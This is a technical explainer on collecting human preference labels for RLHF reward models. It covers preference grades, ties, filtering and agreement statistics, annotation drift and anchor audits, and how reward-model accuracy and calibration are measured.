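Most projects also ask how strong a preference is. These grades add another source of disagreement, because "better" can mean different things to different people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly chose the middle grade, "better", while those hired through the company Translated leaned towards "slightly better". The two groups worked on different prompts, so the companies' training is only one possible explanation. In its summarisation project, OpenAI corrected for differences in how labellers used its nine-point confidence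 scale by finding the point above which each labeller agreed with the researchers 80% of the time.

Meta used grades in training. For Llama 2 (2023), its researchers changed the Bradley-Terry loss so that a stronger preference required a larger difference in scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared this margin loss with one of their own, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

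$\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and $m$ is the grade, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If a response graded "much better" leads by two points, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31, because the lead is less than the required three points. On RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed response pairs, the ordinary and margin losses both gave 91.5% and the scaled loss gave 92.7%. The grades therefore held some useful information, though the gain is small and comes from a single benchmark.

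Projects differ most over ties. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark ties, then dropped them from training. Anthropic and Meta forced a choice, and Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest grade of preference. Nvidia forced a choice to stop annotators from avoiding a decision. This has some support, because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had received the same helpfulness score. In the other cases, a forced choice turns indifference into random disagreement, which a tie option would have removed. Nvidia did add a "neither response is valid" option for pairs such as two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. Anthropic's public data lacks this option.

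Nvidia also asked annotators to justify each choice in writing. These justifications help reviewers tell mistakes from considered judgments. They also revealed a flaw in the form, because a few annotators wrote that the responses were equal, which the form didn't let them select. The justifications are weaker evidence of what drove the choice. A language model that classified the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications found style factors such as friendliness in only 5.9% of them, but annotators who have just read guidelines about instructions and correctness will tend to write about those. Training on the justifications didn't improve accuracy. A model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one trained to name only the winner.

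### Extra labels and deleted labels

Collecting one label per pair is cheapest, and OpenAI usually did this in its summarisation project. For pairs with three labels, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce about the same gain. If each labeller and researcher got a random 17% of pairs wrong, a single labeller would agree with a researcher on 72% of pairs, and the majority of three labellers would agree with a researcher on 78%.

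In adjudication, someone examines conflicting labels and decides the final label. This works best for misreadings, which a second look can reveal. At scale, developers more often collect extra labels and discard outliers. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) began with three annotators per response and added two more if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. They then kept the three scores closest to each other. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the company that supplied the annotators removed the work of those who often disagreed with others. Finally, Nvidia dropped any pair on which the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. The dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

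Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the last filter. The first increase followed both clearer instructions and the removal of outliers and unreliable annotators, so it is unclear how much of it came from people judging more alike. Kappa for coherence was much lower, ending at 0.428. Nearly all the responses were coherent, which lowers kappa.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much deleting data can raise measured agreement without any annotator changing an answer. Its raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels per pair and dropping the 10% of pairs on which those three still spanned more than two points raised it to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero, another 22%, raised it to 0.878.

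Such a filter can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, and the developer kept only the pairs on which their grades spanned at most two points. About 28% of pairs would remain, with a kappa of 0.83. Nvidia's annotators did far better than chance, but the evidence for that is the raw figure of 0.489 and the small share of pairs that the filter removed. HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.890 was also calculated after filtering, so it doesn't show how often the dataset's 6,400 annotators agreed before filtering.

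| Project | Annotators | Form of the label | Removed before training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40, screened by test | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses, ties allowed | Ties | 72.6% |
| Anthropic (2022) | Crowd workers chosen for their writing | Forced choice with strength | Weakest preferences | About 63%, with researchers |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 3 to 5 sets of scores per response | About half of all annotations | Kappa 0.465, then 0.791 |
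| HelpSteer2-Preference | Same project | 3 to 5 graded choices | Outliers, wide spreads, averages near zero | Kappa 0.489, then 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400, many of them specialists | 3 to 5 graded choices with reasons | Outliers, wide spreads, invalid pairs, averages near zero | Kappa 0.890 after filtering |

### From several labels to one

Majority vote, the simplest way to combine labels, treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous choice. Nvidia's rule averages the three closest grades and rounds the result, which can discard pairs that a majority vote would keep. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero and the rule discards the pair.

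Training on every label preserves the split. If $k$ of $n$ annotators prefer the first response, the loss for the pair is

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the first response's lead. This loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\big(k/(n-k)\big)$, so a two-to-one split pulls the lead towards 0.69 points, while a majority label always pushes it higher. In practice the benefit may be small, because a reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once with the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that training on all labels made their reward model no better at recognising contested pairs.

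A developer can also give some annotators more weight. If annotators make independent mistakes and annotator $j$ is right with probability $a_j$, the best weight for that person's vote is $\log\big(a_j/(1-a_j)\big)$. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the first kind outvotes two of the second. Developers don't know the right answers, so they usually estimate $a_j$ from how often an annotator agrees with everyone else, or with the researchers on a set of test items. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes then looks the same as a careless one and loses influence on every pair. Removing annotators for low agreement, as Nvidia's supplier did, is the extreme case, where every weight is one or zero.

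### What consistency buys

Reward models keep most of their accuracy even when many training labels are randomly wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

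The Bradley-Terry model explains why. If the true probability of preferring a response is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the probability in the data becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 30% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference becomes 66%. Most labels still favour the better response, so the reward model's accuracy needn't fall, but the difference in reward shrinks from 2.20 points to 0.66. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise. They didn't train policies on these models, but in RL the smaller reward differences would be weighed against the same KL penalty, so noise could do more damage than accuracy suggests.

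Noisy labels are still a concern for two reasons. First, reporting accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the results look better than they are. A reward model that peaks at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of that peak by guessing, so the model with the lowest figure in the study, 78.9% for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data, may be close to useless. Second, annotators' mistakes aren't random. If most annotators are misled by confident errors or long answers, their mistakes are consistent, and the reward model learns them as preferences.

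Measuring agreement can't reveal that problem. Nvidia's code annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and they agreed well after filtering, with a kappa of 0.897. But a reward model trained on their labels alone scored only 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that this mismatch explains the low score. The filtered labels from both of the project's suppliers were also consistent, yet length affected the reward models trained on them differently. The model trained on the English labels preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual labels, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

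Having the same annotators evaluate the finished model would hide such lessons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous" because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please those annotators.

Removing doubtful pairs mostly didn't help in OpenAI's summarisation project. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement brought no benefit.

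Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got a more encouraging result by testing the trained policy as well. They first trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. They then ranked those pairs by the absolute difference between the two scores, kept the pairs with the largest differences, trained a new reward model on them and ran PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset:

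| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered pairs | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filtered reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the others, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown no benefit. The size of the gain is uncertain because each subset's figure is the best result from several subset sizes, and for Mistral even a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance. GPT-4 also isn't a substitute for users with different tastes.

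The theory behind the filter is weaker than the experiment. Lin and colleagues argue that a single label misstates the loss for a contested pair, because it gives full weight to one response when it should give weight $p$ to one and $1-p$ to the other. For one pair, the squared error is

$$(1-p)^2 \,\log^2\!\frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{1 - \sigma(\Delta)}$$

They average the two factors separately and conclude that pairs with high $p$ are best. But in their set-up $p$ is the reward model's $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the factors vary together. The error is then zero for an evenly split pair and largest when $p$ is near 0.8. A simpler explanation is that the labels on pairs with similar scores are mostly noise. GPT-4 judged a sample of the training pairs and agreed with the human labels on 83% of those with the largest score differences, but on fewer than half of those with the smallest.

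Selecting from existing datasets is cheaper than annotating new data. Skywork-Preference (2024) did this with data labelled partly by people and partly by AI. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different preference datasets and tested it on RM-Bench, where style and correctness often conflict. It reached 73.6% with Skywork-Preference, 77.3% with HelpSteer2-Preference and up to 82.4% with part of their own new data. The datasets also differ in prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the higher scores can't be attributed to careful annotation alone.

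### The objection to filtering

Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree also removes some minority views. Wang and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that annotators can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and gives this as a reason for not setting a stricter limit on disagreement. The outlier rule is harder to defend because it can discard real preferences. If three annotators like a blunt answer and two find it rude, the rule drops the two dissenting ratings and records a consensus.

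Filtering can also remove the hardest and most useful comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed least when comparing two summaries from the same RL policy. A reward model has to make these comparisons during RL, so a filter that favours easy pairs may leave it poorly prepared for them. Lin and colleagues found that results generally improved as they removed the closest pairs, but worsened when they kept less than about half of the data. They suggest that the reward model had begun to learn an oversimplified preference.

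The best reply is that keeping a contested pair doesn't protect the minority either. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent two groups who want different things, whichever way the pair is labeled. A handful of labels also can't show that two such groups exist. If 60% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all agree on 28% of such pairs. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring an even split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels for one pair.

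This reply justifies leaving contested pairs out of an ordinary reward model's training set, but not deleting them. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because the individual labels still existed, including those for the pairs Nvidia had filtered out.

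## How can preference labels be kept consistent over time?

*Annotation drift* is a change over time in how people would label the same item. Developers often look for it by tracking inter-annotator agreement, but agreement can stay high over months of preference labelling while the annotators' shared standard slowly changes, and it can fall when nobody's judgement has changed.

### Four causes of change

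Preference labels can become inconsistent when an annotator judges the same pair differently on different days, when new annotators bring different standards, or when the developer revises the guidelines. Responses may also become harder to tell apart as the model improves.

Meta saw this last change while collecting over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators increasingly rated one response "negligibly better" or said they were unsure, and chose "significantly better" less often. Meta attributes this to each batch coming from better models, so that annotators were more often choosing between two good responses. But Meta was also hiring annotators throughout, so better models may not have been the only cause.

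The Bradley-Terry model shows how large the effect on agreement can be. If two annotators each prefer the better response with probability $p$ and choose independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When the better response's lead shrinks from two points to one, $p$ falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and the annotators' agreement falls from 79% to 61%, even though neither annotator has changed. The same formula gives the probability that one annotator makes the same choice twice, so self-consistency on recent pairs would fall too. To separate a change in the annotators from a change in the responses, a developer needs some pairs that stay the same.

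Meta later excluded close pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training only on pairs that annotators had graded "better" or "significantly better". Such a filter discards a growing share of the data as a model improves.

A new annotator can change the labels much more abruptly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text contained stigma fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning annotators.

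Revised guidelines are meant to change labels, and they can do so just as suddenly. A new tie-breaking rule, such as Nvidia's preference for the shorter response, will flip many labels on close pairs. The old labels were correct under the old rule, but a reward model trained on both old and new labels will learn a mixture of the two rules.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Few projects publish how often annotators repeat their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Since different annotators usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, this result suggests that much of the disagreement between them could come from individual inconsistency rather than settled differences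 in taste.

The evidence is thin, however, because with only 75 comparisons the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79%. The form also allowed "about the same", so some of the changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals. Participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences, although a gap this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

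Consistency also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But the annotators were rating how similar two responses were, and two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. Shvets (2026) reports in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that an expert who relabelled three Sumerian myths months later divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

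### When there may be no preference to repeat

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use inconsistency to ask whether annotators had a preference in the first place. They divide annotators' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to fill in the form. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
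- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Another annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
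- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and when the wording changes.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people score the harmfulness of prompts. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

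These percentages are poor estimates of how often annotators contradict themselves. The researchers matched pairs by prompt, but PRISM's scores are for responses, and a good and a bad answer to the same prompt should get different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs they examined further, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways the researchers thought should affect the rating. On the other three, which they considered equivalent, annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Also, both datasets contain ratings of single items, so a 15-point change in a rating doesn't show that the annotator would have reversed a choice between two responses.

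Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In their appendix, which uses simulated panels of five people, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

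This analysis measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will therefore seem less consistent than someone who gives them all the same score. The flips show that a harm label can depend heavily on who votes, but the excluded annotators weren't necessarily guessing.

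### Published measurements of drift

Few published studies measure drift or fatigue, and most of those cover tasks other than preference labelling. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling conversations. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer project, recording when each of three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

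The students agreed almost perfectly on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, with a kappa of 0.98, but kappa was 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and apply similar criteria. The students may instead have sat together and discussed their answers, since three people working separately would seldom reach the same tweet within a minute, and this happened 901 times. The later batches also had the longest delays, which makes it hard to separate the effect of delay from that of fatigue.

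The researchers also suspected that two students had begun labelling on autopilot, because they more often gave the same label several times in a row. The three students' average runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But a random ordering of the dataset's overall mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6, so the longer runs are weak evidence of autopilot.

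The best measurement of drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and choose a winner, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late in the period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

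Turnover among visitors doesn't explain the rise. Chen and colleagues compared returning voters with their own earlier votes and still found an increase of 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in later months were also harsher, even in their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

An annotator who becomes equally stricter about both responses in a preference pair will still prefer the same one. Greater strictness can change labels such as "acceptable" or "4 out of 5", however, so a developer who pools them across years mixes different standards. Preferences can still drift if annotators begin to weigh criteria differently, for example by caring more about length.

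Arena's voters were volunteers without guidelines, so paid annotators may drift less. The models stayed the same, but visitors kept writing new prompts, and the voting records don't include the text. Controlling for the prompts' language, type and difficulty barely changed the increase, but the researchers could not compare votes on identical responses.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Drift is harder to detect when all annotators' judgement shifts in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause this, because annotators who spend a long time with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Their paper presents a hypothesis and an audit design, but no data. They cite evidence of psychological strain mainly from content moderation, and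 acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking.

Their model shows why more labels wouldn't remove such a bias. If a share $f$ of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, however many labels the developer collects. A reward model that fits these labels gives the validating response a lead of 0.12 points. In theory, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective would then multiply the odds of that response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is about 400 for InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, and $f$ and $\delta$ are invented values, so this calculation shows only that a small,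 consistent bias can matter.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that an annotator's preference for validating responses will grow with cumulative exposure to distressing content, and that labels will drift within a working session. Their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes. The most direct tests require records of what each annotator saw and when, which outside researchers don't usually have.

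### Hidden repeats, anchors and records

Hidden repeats measure whether individual annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and after at least 20 other items. A 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but that number can identify only very unreliable annotators. Someone who is truly 70% consistent could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. Narrowing that range to 60% to 80% takes about 80 repeats.

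The form must not show the earlier answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences, so people who review their own past labels may approve whatever label they see.

To measure drift over a project, a developer can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of pairs with reference labels that annotators relabel at intervals without knowing which pairs are anchors. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) similarly repeated nine published annotation tasks to test their reliability, some every week and others at least three months apart. The set should include close pairs, since annotators' judgement of these may change while they still label obvious pairs correctly. Anchors also need to be replaced gradually, because annotators may begin to recognise them and old responses don't resemble those of newer models. Using the old and new anchors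 together for one round keeps the results comparable.

Each label should carry the annotator's identity, the date and the version of the guidelines. When new staff arrive, they should label some of the same pairs as the existing staff during the same week. With these records, a developer can usually tell the causes apart:

| What has changed | Agreement between annotators on new pairs | Agreement with the anchor labels |
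|---|---|---|
| Annotators have become less consistent | Falls | Falls, and so do scores on hidden repeats |
| New staff judge differently | Falls | Falls mainly among new staff |
| The guidelines | Rises or falls | Falls from the date of the new version |
| The responses are harder to tell apart | Falls | Stays the same |
| Everybody's standards have moved together | May stay the same | Falls |

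Chen and colleagues show that fixed references can also help correct drift. For each model, they used votes on pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that change from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They caution that developers shouldn't always remove drift, because it may reflect a real change in users' needs.

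### A worked audit

Suppose annotators match 85% of the anchor labels in the first round and 78% in a later one. If each round used a different random sample of $n$ anchors, the usual test statistic would be

$$z = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = 0.815$$

With 200 anchors per round, $z$ is about 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 500, it is about 2.9, which is strong evidence of a real change. An audit with 200 anchors would miss a true fall of this size more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 480 anchors per round.

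The formula also assumes the labels are independent. If ten annotators label 20 anchors each, one person's unusual standard affects 20 labels. With a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same person, the 200 labels hold about as much information as 103 independent ones, and $z$ drops to about 1.3.

Developers normally relabel the same anchors, which calls for a paired test. Annotators tend to miss the same difficult anchors in both rounds, and those anchors contain no information about change. McNemar's test ignores them and uses only the anchors whose result changed:

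$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

$b$ is the number of anchors that annotators matched only in the first round, and $c$ is the number they matched only in the second. With 200 anchors, the fall from 85% to 78% is a drop from 170 matches to 156, so $b - c$ is 14. If $b$ is 20 and $c$ is 6, $z$ is 2.7. If $b$ is 37 and $c$ is 23, $z$ is only 1.8, because so many changes in both directions suggest that the labels are generally unstable. The first formula gives 1.8 in both cases.

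When few labels change, an exact version of the test is safer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged, among other things, whether passages in research papers were annoying, and each relabelled 80 hidden repeats. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which shows no sign of drift. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, too few changes to show drift (exact test, p = 0.5). Even so, that annotator's share of "annoying" labels had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of recent papers labelled on different days.

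If the audit finds a fall in agreement, the developer should break it down by annotator and date before discarding any labels. Overall agreement of 78% could mean that experienced staff still match 85% of the anchors while an equal number of new staff match 71%. In that case, the new staff need training and the older labels are fine. If the fall began with a new version of the guidelines, the anchor labels may be out of date. Experts should then relabel the anchors under the new rules and keep both sets, so the developer can identify which kinds of older training pairs need relabelling.

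## How is reward-model accuracy measured, and what does a score mean?

Developers normally keep some of their preference labels out of training and use them as a test. The reward model's *accuracy* is the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Perfect accuracy is usually unattainable because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes and disagreements as the training labels. Some public benchmarks use answers that a person or program has checked, which makes higher accuracy possible but changes what it measures.

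### Pairwise accuracy

For $n$ labelled pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r_\phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the preferred response scores higher and 0 otherwise. *RewardBench* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first public benchmark for reward models and applies this rule to a fixed set of pairs.

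Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores in a pair are. Suppose two reward models rank every pair the same way, but the second one's scores are ten times as large. Their accuracy is identical, yet in RL the second reward counts ten times as heavily against the same KL penalty. Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses to one prompt, which affects how fast the policy learns.

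Accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test. A reward model that easily distinguishes good answers from poor ones may be useless for ranking the similar, mostly good answers that a trained policy produces.

### What guessing would score

Random guessing scores 50% on pairs, but a simple rule can sometimes do better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether reward models could predict people's clear choices between a response that drew on memories of their earlier chats and one that didn't. People chose the response without memories 55.0% of the time, so always picking it would have scored 55.0%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models, scored 52.9%. With 291 comparisons, the margin of error is about six points, so the model may have done no better than guessing. It picked the response with memories in 81.1% of comparisons when its input included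 those memories, and in 19.6% when the researchers removed them.

Other tests ask the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, and guessing then gives 25%. Scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable. If the errors in the scores follow the same logistic pattern as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the three wrong responses are equally hard to reject, a pairwise accuracy of $p$ corresponds to

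$$\text{best-of-four accuracy} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{p/(1-p) + 3}$$

A reward model that gets 90% on pairs would therefore get 75% on sets of four, and one that gets 80% on pairs would get 57%.

### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if annotators choose the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the difference in scores. For a one-point difference, the predicted rate is 73%.

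One common measure is the Brier score, the average of $(1-\hat p)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25. Two reward models can both be right on 70% of pairs but have different Brier scores. If the first always scores one response 0.85 points above the other, it gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of being the annotator's choice, and its Brier score is 0.21. If the second always has a gap of two points, that probability is 88% and its Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than always predicting 50%.

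Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, and their results allow a rough check of calibration. Where the models' average lead was close to zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 54.4% of the time, about what a calibrated model would predict. Larger leads are harder to interpret. The annotator who preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice chose the response that scored 5.86 points lower on average. Taken literally, that gap means annotators should make that choice about once in 350 times. The annotator may have made a mistake, or the reward models may have been overconfident, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

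### Accuracy by strength of preference

An average also hides which pairs the reward model gets wrong. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations and reported accuracy separately for each grade of preference:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
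|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

The safety reward model was nearly always right when the annotator saw a large difference between the two responses, but its overall accuracy was only 64.5%. The unweighted average of its accuracy across the four preference grades is 72.9%, so pairs with small differences must have made up most of the test set.

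The mix of pairs in the test set can change overall accuracy considerably. If the four grades made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the test set, the same safety model would score 79%. With those shares reversed, it would score 67%. As a policy improves, its developer will collect more close pairs and may see accuracy fall even though the reward model is no worse.

Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. That is plausible early in training, when the policy still produces bad answers. Later, the reward model mostly has to compare similar responses, and on those both of Meta's reward models were only a few points better than guessing.

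Accuracy also depends on the source of the pairs. Across six test sets, Meta's helpfulness model scored from 62.8% on Meta's own safety data to 80.0% on SHP, a public dataset built from Reddit posts. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used.

### The limit set by noisy labels

Agreement between annotators gives an idea of the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose one response in every pair is truly better, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

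$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so $e$ is about 0.16. A perfect reward model would match a label whenever the annotator was right, so it would score about 84%. At Anthropic's 63% agreement, the limit would be roughly 75%. More labels per pair raise this limit. Against the majority label of three InstructGPT contractors, a perfect reward model would score about 93%.

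Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% for those whose labels were not.

To compare these figures with the limit, let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the truly better response. The model matches a label when it and the annotator are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability $q(1-e) + (1-q)e$. Setting this equal to the measured accuracy gives a $q$ of 83% for the familiar contractors and 79% for the unfamiliar ones. On these assumptions, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 72.4% was about as reliable as a single contractor, who was right 84% of the time.

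The 2.8-point drop is a first sign that the assumptions are too simple. If contractors' mistakes were purely random, a new contractor would be as predictable as a familiar one. The reward models had probably learned some habits of the people who labelled their training data.

A bigger problem is that some pairs are harder than others. The calculation gives every pair the same error rate, and this is the most favourable case. At the other extreme, contractors might always agree on 45.2% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They would still agree on 72.6% of all pairs, since the coins match half the time. But a reward model could do no better than guess on the coin-toss pairs, so its expected accuracy could not exceed 72.6% either. In general, if annotators choose independently,

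$$a \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For InstructGPT, the accuracy limit is between 72.6% and 84%, so its reward model was between 11 points below the limit and almost at it. Meta's results, broken down by how strong the preference was, suggest that difficulty varies a lot, so the limit is probably well below 84%.

Errors that annotators share are worse, because they can give a less accurate reward model a higher score. Suppose every annotator prefers a confident wrong answer on 10% of pairs, and makes enough random mistakes on the others to keep agreement at 72.6%. A reward model that always picked the better response would score 73%. One that had learned to prefer the same wrong answers, but was right on the other pairs, would score 83%, so a developer comparing scores would choose it.

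The limit also assumes that a reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. A model that adjusted its scores to each person's taste could exceed it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this ability with preferences that differ from person to person. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored at most 76% in each of the three domains, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 67% and 72%. Label noise explains few of these errors, since an oracle gets nearly everything right.

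### RewardBench and RM-Bench

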